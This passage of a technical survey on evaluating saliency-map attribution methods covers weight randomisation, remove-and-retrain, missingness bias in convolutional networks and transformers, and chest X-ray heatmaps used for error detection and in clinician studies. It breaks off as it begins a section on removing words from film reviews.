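Strong activations in the trained layers also tend to stay influential. Suppose the activations in one group are at least ten times as large as those in another group with the same number of activations. By their theorem, the probability that the smaller activations outweigh a positive contribution from the larger ones under random weights is at most about 3 per cent. In ResNet-34, skip connections carry signals around a randomised layer, and the logits before and after randomising one layer were still clearly correlated.

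This explains the similarity early in the cascade better than the similarity at the end, when the X-ray network had no trained layers left but its heatmap looked the same. That heatmap wouldn't help a user who wants to know what the network learned from the X-rays, though one could argue that a faithful heatmap should show edges because a random network does respond to them.

Binder and colleagues agree that changing the weights should change the heatmap, but they would use the test only to check for any effect, not to rank the methods that pass. They suggest comparing only the pixels that the unrandomised layers respond to, and excluding what passes through skip connections. But both changes are hard to define in general or depend on the architecture, so the test would no longer apply to every network in the same way.

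### Recent uses of the test

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both tests to networks that locate objects as well as name them. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the cascade to HiT, a transformer for image classification, and found little similarity between its heatmaps before and after randomisation. The paper takes this as a sign that the heatmaps highlight the regions the model uses, but the result doesn't show that, because noise would also have given a low similarity. Passing the test shows that a heatmap doesn't depend on the image alone, not that it highlights the right pixels.

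In *Hidden Monotonicity*, Zimmermann and Loho (2026) cite the criticism by Binder and colleagues and use the test only to supplement others. They randomised the last three layers of VGG16 and measured similarity in three ways. The table shows some of their results; lower values mean greater sensitivity to the weights. Deconvolution is an older relative of guided backpropagation. SplitCAM and SplitLRP are new methods from the paper, which rewrites the network as the difference of two networks with non-negative weights.

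| Method | HOG | Signed rank correlation | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.188 | 0.416 | 0.353 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.303 | 0.102 | 0.584 |
| Deconvolution | 0.985 | 0.999 | 0.481 |
| SplitCAM, one version | 0.804 | 0.186 | 0.148 |
| SplitLRP, one version | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.471 |

A different method scores best on each measure. Deconvolution seems more sensitive than Integrated Gradients by SSIM, although its pixel ranking hardly changed. Zimmermann and Loho say that SplitCAM depends more on the learned weights than all the existing methods they tested, but only the SSIM column supports this consistently.

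Guided backpropagation again did well on other tests. The highest-scoring pixel in its early-layer heatmaps fell on the object in 88 per cent of images, compared with 80 per cent for Integrated Gradients. Guided backpropagation also did better on a deletion test.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Randomisation can't show whether the highlighted pixels matter. Deleting them is the obvious check, but the prediction may change merely because the altered photograph looks strange. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to separate the two effects with a procedure called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

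1. Train a network and compute a heatmap for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from random weights on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Compare the result with a random control, which removes the same share of pixels at random, and with an edge detector.

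Accuracy should fall further when the attribution is better. Hooker and colleagues removed between 10 and 90 per cent of the pixels and trained five networks for each setting.

Removing a random 90 per cent of the pixels from ImageNet photographs cut the original network's accuracy from 76.7 to 0.5 per cent. A network retrained on such images reached 63.5 per cent, so most of the original drop came from the network's unfamiliarity with the altered images rather than from lost information.

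Another test of ROAR used artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, and a ranking that put those four last. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it didn't fall until all the uninformative features, 75 per cent of the total, had been removed.

The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of retrained networks after 90 per cent of the pixels were removed. Birdsnap contains photographs of birds, and Food 101 contains photographs of dishes.

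| Pixels removed first | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|
| None removed | 66.7 | 84.5 |
| Random pixels | 38.1 | 68.4 |
| Edge detector | 44.3 | 69.6 |
| Raw gradient | 56.1 | 78.4 |
| Guided backpropagation | 59.8 | 75.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 60.3 | 80.9 |
| SmoothGrad | 65.0 | 83.1 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.4 | 8.3 |
| VarGrad | 9.2 | 15.7 |

Removing random pixels did more damage than removing the pixels ranked highest by the raw gradient, guided backpropagation, Integrated Gradients or SmoothGrad. When only 10 per cent of the pixels were removed, the differences were much smaller, and guided backpropagation did slightly better than random.

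SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradients of the noisy copies before averaging them, and VarGrad takes the variance of those gradients. Both were far better than random. SmoothGrad may have done poorly partly because its ranking starts with large positive scores, so pixels with large negative scores, which may matter just as much, are removed last. Squaring without averaging was enough to make the raw gradient, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients slightly better than random. Hooker and colleagues could not explain the much larger gains of the two averaging methods, but noticed that both tended to remove whole objects.

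The shape of the gaps may explain some of this. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half of each bird photograph in another dataset. A retrained network reached 71 per cent accuracy when they removed single pixels at random, but only 28 per cent when they removed one random rectangle. They used no model to choose what to remove in either case. A network can fill in scattered pixels from their neighbours more easily than it can fill in a large hole.

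Song and colleagues then blurred the heatmaps of existing methods. Blurring can't add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had similarly found that smoothing its own method's heatmaps brought the results on small photographs up to the level of Grad-CAM.

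The gaps can also reveal the label, since a heron-shaped hole still looks like a heron. A variant of the test called ROAD is designed to prevent this leak, but blurring also improved results on ROAD in 78 of 81 comparisons.

### A different model

Another problem with retraining is that it tests a different network from the one the heatmap explains. Suppose two features always have the same value and the original network uses only the first. A correct attribution gives the first feature all the credit. If we remove that feature and retrain, the new network learns to use the second and is just as accurate, so the correct attribution fails the test. Photographs contain a lot of this kind of redundancy.

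Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that removing pixels at several levels can reveal redundancy, because accuracy drops sharply once the last copy of the information is gone. They also argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network.

The random rectangles weaken that second argument, because they lowered accuracy without using information from any network. Song and colleagues make the same point with an example of two pixels, where only the first determines the label. If an attribution correctly identifies the pixel that is important to each network, removing that pixel will sometimes mean removing the second one, which leaves the label readable. A rule that always selects the first pixel gets a better score, even though it contains no information about the network.

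A good ROAR result is thus evidence that the removed pixels contained information about the label that a network could not get from the remaining pixels. Finding out whether the original network used that information requires testing that network on altered images again.

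## Removing image patches from a convolutional network and a transformer

Black squares on a photograph can confuse a convolutional network but hardly affect a transformer. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) removed more and more of each photograph from the input of two image classifiers, one of each type. The convolutional network often responded to the pattern of the gaps instead of to what was left of the picture. This error, which the researchers call missingness bias, affects attribution methods that cover parts of an image and the deletion tests used to compare attribution methods.

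### Why a transformer can leave a patch out

A convolutional network's filters need a number at every position, so a removed patch must be filled with other values. Filters that detect edges also respond to the border of a blacked-out patch.

A vision transformer cuts a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches of 16 by 16. It turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. The remaining layers use self-attention, which combines information from all the tokens in a weighted average and works with any number of them. Jain and colleagues remove a patch by dropping its token before the self-attention layers. The other tokens keep their original positions.

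Suppose three patches have attention weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Dropping the last patch raises the other two weights to 0.67 and 0.33. Blacking it out instead leaves a third token, which now represents a black square and still gets a share of the attention.

Dropping tokens still gives the transformer an input unlike those it was trained on, because ordinary training always uses all 196 tokens. It takes an experiment to find out whether the model still works well with 98.

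### Crosswords and mazes

Jain and colleagues used ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 26 million parameters, and ViT-S, a transformer with 22 million. They trained both on ImageNet and tested them on 10,000 photographs, blacking out patches for the ResNet and dropping tokens for the ViT. They removed patches either at random, from most to least salient, or from least to most salient, using a ResNet-50's saliency map to rank the patches for both models.

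For one photograph of a flatworm, the ResNet's prediction changed to "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were missing. The ViT's prediction stayed "flatworm" or changed to "sea slug". When a random half of every photograph was removed, the ResNet's predictions shifted towards a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, while the ViT's stayed spread across the classes. Blacking out a quarter of the image was enough to make the ResNet's predictions largely unrelated to its original ones.

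The ResNet's predictions also changed quickly when the least salient patches were removed first. Saliency is only a rough guide to importance, so some of those patches may have mattered. But losing information about a flatworm doesn't explain why the ResNet would classify the image as a crossword.

The main comparison changes both the architecture and the removal operator. To separate their effects, Jain and colleagues also blacked out patches for the ViT. The ViT then showed much less bias than the ResNet, but more than it did with dropped tokens, so both the architecture and the removal operator matter. For the ResNet, filling patches with the average colour, random colours or random noise gave results close to those for black. Blurring reduced the bias, but a person could still roughly recognise the object in a fully blurred photograph.

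### Occlusion, RISE and LIME

Black-box methods for images are the most vulnerable to missingness bias because altered images are their only source of evidence. The simplest is occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus introduced for convolutional networks in 2014. It slides a grey square across the image and gives each position a leave-one-out score, which is the drop in the output when the square covers that position. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) found that the result depends strongly on how many features the method removes at once, so the size of the square matters.

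RISE, by Petsiuk and colleagues, covers many regions at a time. It makes small random grids of ones and zeros, enlarges them smoothly to the size of the photograph and uses them as masks. A pixel's score is the average class probability across the masked copies, weighted by how visible the pixel was in each. If three copies get probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, a pixel visible only in the first two copies scores 0.7, and one visible only in the last two copies scores 0.4. The soft edges of the masks let RISE score individual pixels, according to *Smooth-edged Perturbations Improve Perturbation-based Image Explanations* (2024).

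Suppose that covering a patch of sand lowers the probability of "flatworm" from 0.9 to 0.6, only because the black square looks like part of a crossword. Occlusion gives the sand a score of 0.3, although the sand was irrelevant. The same error on every patch would not change the ranking of patches, but a black square stands out more on pale sand than on dark rock, so the error can vary between patches.

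Jain and colleagues measured how the method of removing patches affects LIME, which fits its linear surrogate to copies of the image with random patches missing. They used 1,000 copies per explanation and repeated the procedure with eight fill colours, made by switching red, green and blue fully on or off. For each of the 28 pairs of colours, they compared the sets of top-scoring patches. The ResNet's explanations agreed little more than random ones did. The ViT's explanations were identical for every colour because its patches were removed by dropping tokens, which involves no colour, so their agreement doesn't show that they were correct.

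The correctness test removed the top-scoring patches and counted how many predictions stayed the same. Each model was tested with four explanations: its own, one from the same architecture trained with a different random seed, one from the other architecture, and a random one. For the ResNet, removing patches changed predictions at about the same rate with all four. For the ViT, its own explanation changed the most predictions, followed by the one from the ViT trained with a different seed, while the ResNet's and the random one had little effect.

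The ResNet result doesn't prove that the model's LIME explanations were worthless. The test blacked out patches just as LIME did, and the damage from the black squares may have hidden differences between the explanations. Either way, a user couldn't have told a good explanation from a random one.

Jain and colleagues then retrained both models with half of the patches missing from each training image. The ResNet's own explanation now beat the other three, while the results for the ViT barely changed. But as with remove-and-retrain, the retrained ResNet is a different model from the one the user wanted to explain.

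### Removing patches without retraining

*Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2022) introduces layer masking, a removal operator for convolutional networks. At every layer, it fills a narrow strip inside the removed region with the average of neighbouring values to avoid giving the filters a sharp edge. It also passes a record of the removed region to the next layer, which discards values that depend only on that region.

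The table shows the area under ResNet-50's accuracy curve as 16-by-16 patches disappear. Higher values mean that the network copes better.

| Removal operator | Random order | Most salient first | Least salient first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.181 | 0.340 | 0.582 |
| Grey | 0.240 | 0.374 | 0.621 |
| Layer masking | 0.577 | 0.484 | 0.703 |

When removed patches were replaced with black or grey, removing patches at random did more damage than removing the most salient ones first. Balasubramanian and Feizi explain that randomly placed squares resemble a maze, while the most salient patches tended to form one connected region. With layer masking, removing the most salient patches first did more damage, as expected, and ResNet-50 kept more than 70 per cent accuracy with half the patches removed.

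Layer masking also improved LIME. With the 20 top-scoring patches greyed out, accuracy was 0.334 for LIME with layer masking, 0.609 with grey patches and 0.701 with black patches (lower is better). This result is more convincing because a test that greys out patches should favour the version of LIME that uses grey patches.

Training can also make a convolutional network tolerate gaps. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) compared two versions of ResNet-50 with the same architecture. The version trained with heavy data augmentation, which alters the training images, confidently predicted the correct class even when patches of the average colour covered much of the photograph, but the standard version did not. Knowing that a network is convolutional is therefore not enough to decide whether grey patches are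 safe. Tolerance of grey patches isn't complete protection either, since Balasubramanian and Feizi found that an augmented ResNet could still use the shape of a gap, such as a gap shaped like sunglasses.

A cheaper correction leaves the network alone and adjusts its outputs. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, give an example in which a transformer detects a brain tumour in a scan but answers "healthy" when irrelevant patches are blacked out, although the tumour is still visible. They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class with and without missing patches:

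bias = Σ q(c) × log[ q(c) / p(c) ]

Here p(c) is the share of complete images assigned to class c, and q(c) is the share after removal. If a model labels half of the complete scans "healthy" but 90 per cent of the altered ones, the bias is 0.37. The measure only detects a shift in the totals, so it would be zero for a model that made equal numbers of errors in both directions.

Their method, MCal, replaces the logits z with Wz + b, choosing the matrix W and the vector b so that predictions for altered images match the original predictions for complete ones. MCal often reduced the bias more than retraining did, and more than changing the transformer to ignore missing patches. In their tests on two medical tables, the tree-based model XGBoost seemed to become more biased when it used its built-in handling of missing values.

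LIME and SHAP explanations of brain scans also got better sufficiency scores after calibration. This is weak evidence that the explanations are faithful, because MCal trains the model to keep its original prediction even when the missing patch contains the tumour, and that training alone tends to improve sufficiency.

### Eleven methods on three models

If a removal operator suits some models better than others, the best attribution method might also depend on the model. Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues tested eleven methods on ResNet-50, the transformer ViT-Base and CLIP, whose image network is also a transformer but learned by matching pictures to captions. They used 5,000 ImageNet photographs and ten sets of medical images (*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, workshop at the CVPR 2026 computer vision conference).

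Averaged over all the datasets and six measures, SmoothGrad came first on ResNet-50, Grad-CAM on ViT-Base and occlusion on CLIP. SmoothGrad was last or nearly last on ViT-Base. Kowsar and colleagues conclude that people should choose a method to suit the architecture.

These overall rankings are fragile. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Grad-CAM ranks first in the main paper, with an average rank of 2.67, but second in the supplement, where it averages 4.50 to guided backpropagation's 3.83. Two of the six measures also have identical values throughout the supplement's ImageNet results, so one measure effectively counts twice in the average rank.

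The separate insertion and deletion scores are more informative. The table gives eight methods' ImageNet scores, taken from the supplement to *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*. Higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores are better.

| Method | ResNet-50 insertion | ResNet-50 deletion | ViT-Base insertion | ViT-Base deletion | CLIP insertion | CLIP deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
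| Grad-CAM | 0.630 | 0.165 | 0.525 | 0.138 | 0.384 | 0.248 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.564 | 0.083 | 0.406 | 0.142 | 0.360 | 0.067 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.368 | 0.056 | 0.257 | 0.163 | 0.173 | 0.093 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.320 | 0.055 | 0.404 | 0.143 | 0.298 | 0.068 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.279 | 0.038 | 0.390 | 0.068 | 0.307 | 0.065 |
| Occlusion | 0.248 | 0.073 | 0.354 | 0.192 | 0.289 | 0.145 |
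| Raw gradient | 0.187 | 0.086 | 0.257 | 0.163 | 0.173 | 0.093 |
| Integrated Gradients, random directions | 0.149 | 0.082 | 0.240 | 0.169 | 0.165 | 0.106 |

Ranking the methods by insertion score gives a similar order across architectures. For all eleven methods, the rank correlation between any two models is between 0.80 and 0.94. The main exception is guided backpropagation, which has the same scores as the raw gradient on both transformers, probably because these networks contain no ReLUs for it to modify. The rankings by deletion score are less consistent, with correlations between models of only 0.41 to 0.71.

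The rankings of saliency methods differ more between the insertion and deletion tests than between architectures. Within each model, the correlation between the two tests' rankings is −0.15 for ResNet-50, 0.46 for ViT-Base and 0.19 for CLIP. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM has the best insertion score and the worst deletion score. Even Integrated Gradients with random directions, which Kowsar and colleagues included as a lower bound, beats it on deletion by 0.082 to 0.165.

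Missingness bias could explain this. Grad-CAM highlights a connected region, so deletion cuts one large hole. Noisier methods scatter the deleted pixels across the photograph, and scattered gaps may disrupt a ResNet's prediction even if those pixels didn't matter. Grad-CAM does beat the random directions on deletion with ViT-Base, where this bias should be weaker, but not with CLIP, so the explanation is incomplete. The definitions of the two tests also don't specify what replaces the missing pixels, so it's hard to tell how much that choice affects the ranking.

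Other experiments suggest that the choice of fill-in value could matter a lot. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) repeated the deletion and insertion tests with nine fill-in values and found that deletion rankings depended too much on the choice to be reliable, on both a ResNet-50 and a ViT. Insertion rankings were more stable, though less so on the ViT. Blücher and colleagues compared Integrated Gradients, the raw gradient and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score back through the network. When they removed the most influential regions first, Integrated Gradients ranked first if the gaps were filled from random training images, but last if a generative model filled them.

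Removing the least influential regions first reversed both results. Blücher and colleagues therefore score a saliency method by the gap between the curves for the two removal orders. An operator that damages every image lowers both curves, so much of its effect cancels out. This score gave consistent rankings across 40 combinations of fill-in method, region shape and model.

*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) avoids large gaps in the images. It removes one patch at a time and compares the drops in the output with the attribution scores. This requires a model specially trained on images with one patch missing. In this test of 23 methods, Integrated Gradients could beat both the Grad-CAM family and perturbation methods, whereas insertion favours Grad-CAM on all three models in the workshop benchmark.

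For an existing model, repeating the test with another operator takes less computation. *MambaLIFT* (2026) does this for VMamba, a newer type of image network. It fixed the average colour as its main operator in advance, then repeated the evaluation with blurred pixels on the same heatmaps.

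## Heatmaps and classifier errors on chest X-rays

Medical image classifiers often come with heatmaps, on the assumption that a doctor will notice when a model relies on the wrong part of a scan. For example, *Hierarchical diagnosis of breast phyllodes tumors enabled by deep learning* advised radiologists that a prediction might be unreliable if the heatmap focused beyond the tumour's edges. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) tested whether heatmaps can give this warning for chest X-rays, and found that a score based on the heatmap added almost nothing to the model's own confidence when predicting errors.

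### Three sites and an anatomical score

Chapagai and colleagues trained a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) on X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States. They tested both on 21,834 other X-rays from the same hospital, 720 from Stanford Hospital and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each pairing of an X-ray with a finding, such as cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), counts as one decision, for a total of 303,768 per model.

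A model flags a finding when its logit exceeds a threshold tuned on NIH data. Between 47 and 66 per cent of the flags were wrong, depending on the model and site, so there were many errors to detect.

The study used Grad-CAM for every decision, and LIME and SHAP for flagged findings on up to 500 X-rays per site. LIME replaced missing regions with zeros, while SHAP used 50 NIH X-rays as baselines, even for patients in Hanoi. Chapagai and colleagues reduced each heatmap to one number, its anatomical enrichment:

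E = (share of attribution inside the chest region) / (share of the image that the region covers)

If the chest region covers 60 per cent of the image and contains 90 per cent of the attribution, E is 1.5. An evenly spread heatmap has an E of 1. Dividing by the region's size accounts for differences in how hospitals frame the chest.

This coarse measure can reveal that a model relies on a marker in the corner of the image, but a heatmap centred on the wrong lung can score as well as one centred on the lesion.

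### Heatmaps against radiologists

A stricter test is whether the highest point of the heatmap falls inside the area that radiologists outlined. With Grad-CAM, it did for 57.5% of 520 findings at Stanford when the classifier was DenseNet-121, and for 38.1% when it was ViT-B/16. When a separate group of radiologists marked the most representative point, it fell inside the outlined area 88.8% of the time.

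The radiologists' outlines and points come from Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*. They compared seven saliency methods on convolutional networks and found that Grad-CAM with DenseNet-121 generally located findings best. Its hit rate was still 29.4 per cent lower than the radiologists' on average across ten findings, and 65.9 per cent lower for lung lesions. Small findings and those with complicated shapes were the hardest to locate, which fits Grad-CAM's low resolution.

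Saporta and colleagues point out that a miss can be the fault of the heatmap or of a model that relies on something other than the disease, like the classifier that recognised cars partly by the road. Their network recognised support devices such as tubes and pacemakers very well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.969, but the heatmap's hit rate for them was only 0.357, and we can't tell from the hit rate alone whether the heatmap or the model was at fault.

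A hit is also ambiguous, because some findings are nearly always in the same place. DenseNet-121's hit rate for cardiomegaly at NIH was 0.964, but a fixed point over the heart would probably do well too. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) compares the models' localisation scores with those of a position-only baseline, which the models beat on a minority of findings. The paper also notes that the radiologist benchmark measures agreement between two groups of radiologists, not with the true extent of the disease, so it is not an upper limit on performance.

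### Separating right flags from wrong ones

A score that detects errors must be higher for correct flags than for wrong ones. Chapagai and colleagues measured this as the probability that a randomly chosen correct flag scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. They compared enrichment with the decision margin, a measure of confidence given by the distance between the model's logit and its threshold.

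They also built a detector that combines the margin with the agreement between the model's outputs for an X-ray and its mirror image. The last column shows how adding Grad-CAM enrichment changed this detector's score.

| Model and site | Enrichment alone | Margin alone | Change from adding enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 | +0.002 |
| DenseNet-121, Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | −0.009 |
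| DenseNet-121, Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | −0.023 |
| ViT-B/16, NIH | 0.524 | 0.660 | 0.000 |
| ViT-B/16, Stanford | 0.536 | 0.656 | +0.005 |
| ViT-B/16, Hanoi | 0.522 | 0.681 | +0.002 |

For DenseNet-121, enrichment was close to chance at NIH and Stanford and useful only in Hanoi. For the transformer, it was close to chance at every site. When the combined detector was calibrated at NIH before deployment, the confidence intervals rule out a gain of more than 0.011 from adding enrichment at any site. When Chapagai and colleagues recalibrated the detector with labels from each site, the limit for flags was higher, at 0.024, but there was still no clear improvement.

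Enrichment failed to distinguish wrong flags from correct ones because their heatmaps were about equally plausible. DenseNet-121's median enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both kinds of flag at all three sites. This similarity is a problem for studies that show clinicians only the model's successes. In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians reviewed 100 heatmaps and judged that 93 per cent focused at least partly on the chest, but all 100 came from correctly classified X-rays. Their ratings therefore do not establish whether heatmaps for errors would look different.

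Noisy labels may have hidden some of the signal at NIH, where software extracted the labels from written reports. Some of the flags counted as wrong there are probably real findings missing from the labels. Enrichment was no better at Stanford, where the labels are a consensus of radiologists, but only 480 DenseNet-121 flags were available there.

Confidence was a modest guide to which flags were wrong, but a better one than enrichment. On the Hanoi X-rays, 56.6 per cent of DenseNet-121's flags were wrong. Keeping only the half with the largest margins reduced this to 42.1 per cent, while keeping only the half with the highest enrichment reduced it to 50.3 per cent. On the NIH X-rays, selecting by enrichment gave a slightly higher error rate than keeping every flag.

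Heatmaps may work better on other images. *The Association Between Heatmap Position and the Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence* found that four algorithms for diagnosing bowel polyps were more often right when more of the heatmap covered the polyp. People had outlined the polyps for comparison, but a false flag on a chest X-ray usually has no lesion to outline, so the same check isn't available. The association also doesn't establish how much information a heatmap would add beyond the algorithm's confidence.

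### A relation that reversed between hospitals

Adding enrichment made DenseNet-121's error detector worse on the Hanoi data because the detector was fitted on NIH data, where enrichment had the opposite relation to errors. Among NIH flags with similar confidence, those with more concentrated heatmaps were slightly more often wrong, so the detector gave enrichment a weight of −0.071. Refitting it on the Hanoi data gave a weight of 0.348.

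Chapagai and colleagues think that much of the change comes from the mix of findings. Their figures for two findings show how this could happen:

| Finding | Median enrichment, NIH | Share of X-rays with the finding, NIH | Share of X-rays with the finding, Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | 1.94 | 2.5% | 10.3% |
| Infiltration | 1.44 | 17.8% | 1.9% |

Cardiomegaly, which produces concentrated heatmaps, was about four times as common in Hanoi. Infiltration, a hazy area in the lung that produces more diffuse heatmaps, was much rarer. DenseNet-121 flagged infiltration 195 times in Hanoi, but only 58 X-rays had it, so at least 70 per cent of those flags were wrong. Enrichment can therefore be higher for correct flags overall just because it is higher for cardiomegaly, even if it doesn't distinguish correct cardiomegaly flags from incorrect ones.

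The results for individual findings support this explanation. DenseNet-121's median score for separating correct from incorrect flags of the same finding was 0.51 at NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi, both close to chance. LIME and SHAP enrichment also became more informative in Hanoi, so the change was not limited to Grad-CAM.

When the model did not flag a finding, a concentrated heatmap was a sign of error at all three sites. DenseNet-121's missed findings had higher enrichment than its correct negatives, probably because the evidence for them was strong but fell just short of the threshold. The margin already captures such near misses. Enrichment noticeably improved their detection only after recalibration with local labels, and even then not for both models at every site.

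Chapagai and colleagues argue that local labels are better used to retune the thresholds. DenseNet-121 detected only 0.8 per cent of oedema cases at Stanford, compared with 42.4 per cent at NIH, although it still ranked X-rays with oedema well above most of those without it.

### The heatmap as a rearranged class score

DenseNet-121 ends in global average pooling, which averages each feature map over all positions before a linear layer computes the logits. In such a network, Grad-CAM's weights are the linear layer's own weights, up to a constant. Before Grad-CAM removes negative values, its heatmap is the same as an older method's class activation map:

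M(u, v) = Σ wₖAₖ(u, v)

Here Aₖ(u, v) is the response of channel k at position (u, v), and wₖ is the channel's weight for the class. The average of M over all positions equals the logit minus the linear layer's bias.

The small example with a channel for striped fur and one for a dog's muzzle shows why. The four "tiger cat" sums were 2.0, −0.4, 1.0 and −1.2, which average 0.35. A network with global average pooling gets the same result by averaging each channel before weighting it. The striped-fur channel averages 1.5 and the muzzle channel averages 1.0, which gives 0.5 × 1.5 − 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.35.

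The heatmap is the class score spread over the image, so a high score and a bright heatmap do not give a doctor two independent pieces of evidence. If the network misclassifies a harmless shadow as a lesion, the shadow both raises the score and brightens the heatmap.

The positions of the responses contain information that the score leaves out, since moving all the responses to another part of the image would change the map but not the logit. Enrichment measures where the responses fall, and for flags it was nearly uncorrelated with the margin. Overlap with the margin therefore can't explain why enrichment failed. The transformer, which has no pooling layer of this kind, gave the same negative result.

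### Grad-CAM on the transformer

The transformer's Grad-CAM heatmaps were poor in other ways too. Their median enrichment was between 0.98 and 1.21, so many were no more concentrated on the chest than an evenly spread heatmap would be. For findings the model flagged at Stanford, the hit rate was only 0.151. Grad-CAM enrichment correlated weakly with LIME and SHAP enrichment, at 0.08 to 0.22, while LIME and SHAP enrichment correlated with each other at 0.51 to 0.62.

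The architecture probably explains much of this. ViT-B/16 makes its prediction from a class token, which gathers information from the image patches through attention. Chapagai and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to the patch tokens just before the last attention layer. Grad-CAM gives each channel one weight for all 400 patches, which discards information about which patches the class token drew on. Earlier layers have also mixed information from different patches, so a token no longer describes only its own part of the X-ray.

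In the benchmark by Kowsar and colleagues, however, Grad-CAM ranked first on a similar transformer, so its weakness may depend on the layer, the images or the measure. Chapagai and colleagues did not try attribution methods designed for transformers. As a check, they used LIME and SHAP, whose enrichment stayed between 0.47 and 0.54 at every site, again close to chance.

Both models passed a short version of the weight randomisation test, in which Chapagai and colleagues randomised the final layer. The new heatmaps' average correlation with the originals was 0.03 for DenseNet-121 and −0.13 for ViT-B/16. DenseNet-121 was almost certain to pass, because its heatmap is a sum weighted by the numbers that the test replaces.

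### Studies with doctors

Chapagai and colleagues did not run a reader study, and a radiologist can judge a heatmap in more detail than enrichment allows. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence that heatmaps can help. In this study, 113 radiologists in the United States each looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. All of them saw the same AI scores, and a randomly chosen group also saw heatmaps.

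Heatmaps raised radiologists' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on X-rays with and without lesions, from 79.1 to 83.8 per cent. Radiologists found 90.4 per cent of the lesions both with and without heatmaps, so the gain came entirely from fewer false alarms. Their accuracy on lesion-free X-rays must have risen from about 68 to 77 per cent.

The heatmaps did not help radiologists catch the AI's errors. Radiologists accepted 82.1 per cent of correct predictions with heatmaps and 72.4 per cent without, but they overruled only 50.8 per cent of wrong predictions with heatmaps, compared with 57.7 per cent without. They seem to have gained by trusting a fairly accurate system more. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) nevertheless cites this experiment as evidence that heatmaps help clinicians tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. Heatmaps did have that effect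 on factory workers in a parallel experiment by Senoner and colleagues, in which the workers overruled 96.9 per cent of wrong predictions with heatmaps and 86.4 per cent without.

*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* also reports a benefit. Three radiologists read 912 CT images first without heatmaps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent, and they read about 25 per cent faster. But they were seeing each image for the second time, and the heatmaps also gave them information about the model's prediction, so the study can't isolate the effect of the explanation.

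*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of 51 studies by Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment with 35 neurosurgeons that measured the effect of heatmaps separately from that of AI predictions. The surgeons' accuracy was 82.5 per cent alone, 87.7 per cent with AI predictions, and 88.5 per cent when SmoothGrad heatmaps were added, but the last increase was not statistically significant. In the only real-time deployment among the review's more rigorous studies, 45 emergency physicians received Grad-CAM heatmaps with AI predictions for chest X-rays and did not change their diagnoses.

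Wrong predictions remain the main danger. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), 94 radiographers and students saw a heatmap and then a diagnosis from an AI that was right on only 12 of 21 limb examinations. The feedback generally improved their accuracy, but not when the AI was wrong. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a larger study, in which 457 clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when they were given a biased AI with explanations, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias.

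Only six of the studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed explicitly tested safety, and two of those found an improvement. In one, doctors saw similar past cases, and in the other, they received arguments for and against a diagnosis.

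## Deleting and masking the words of a film review

A sentiment classifier reads a film review and returns the probability that the review is positive. To score a word, one can remove it and see how far the probability falls, but the result can depend on how the word is removed, even when the word is irrelevant. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of "It's also, clearly, great fun", which a classifier rates as positive with a probability of 0.979. Replacing the second comma with a padding token, which normally fills unused space after a text, lowers this to 0.890. A comma has no bearing on the quality of a film, so the drop probably comes from the misplaced padding token.

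### Ways to remove a word

Suppose the review is "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" and "witty" has to go. There are at least six ways to do this:

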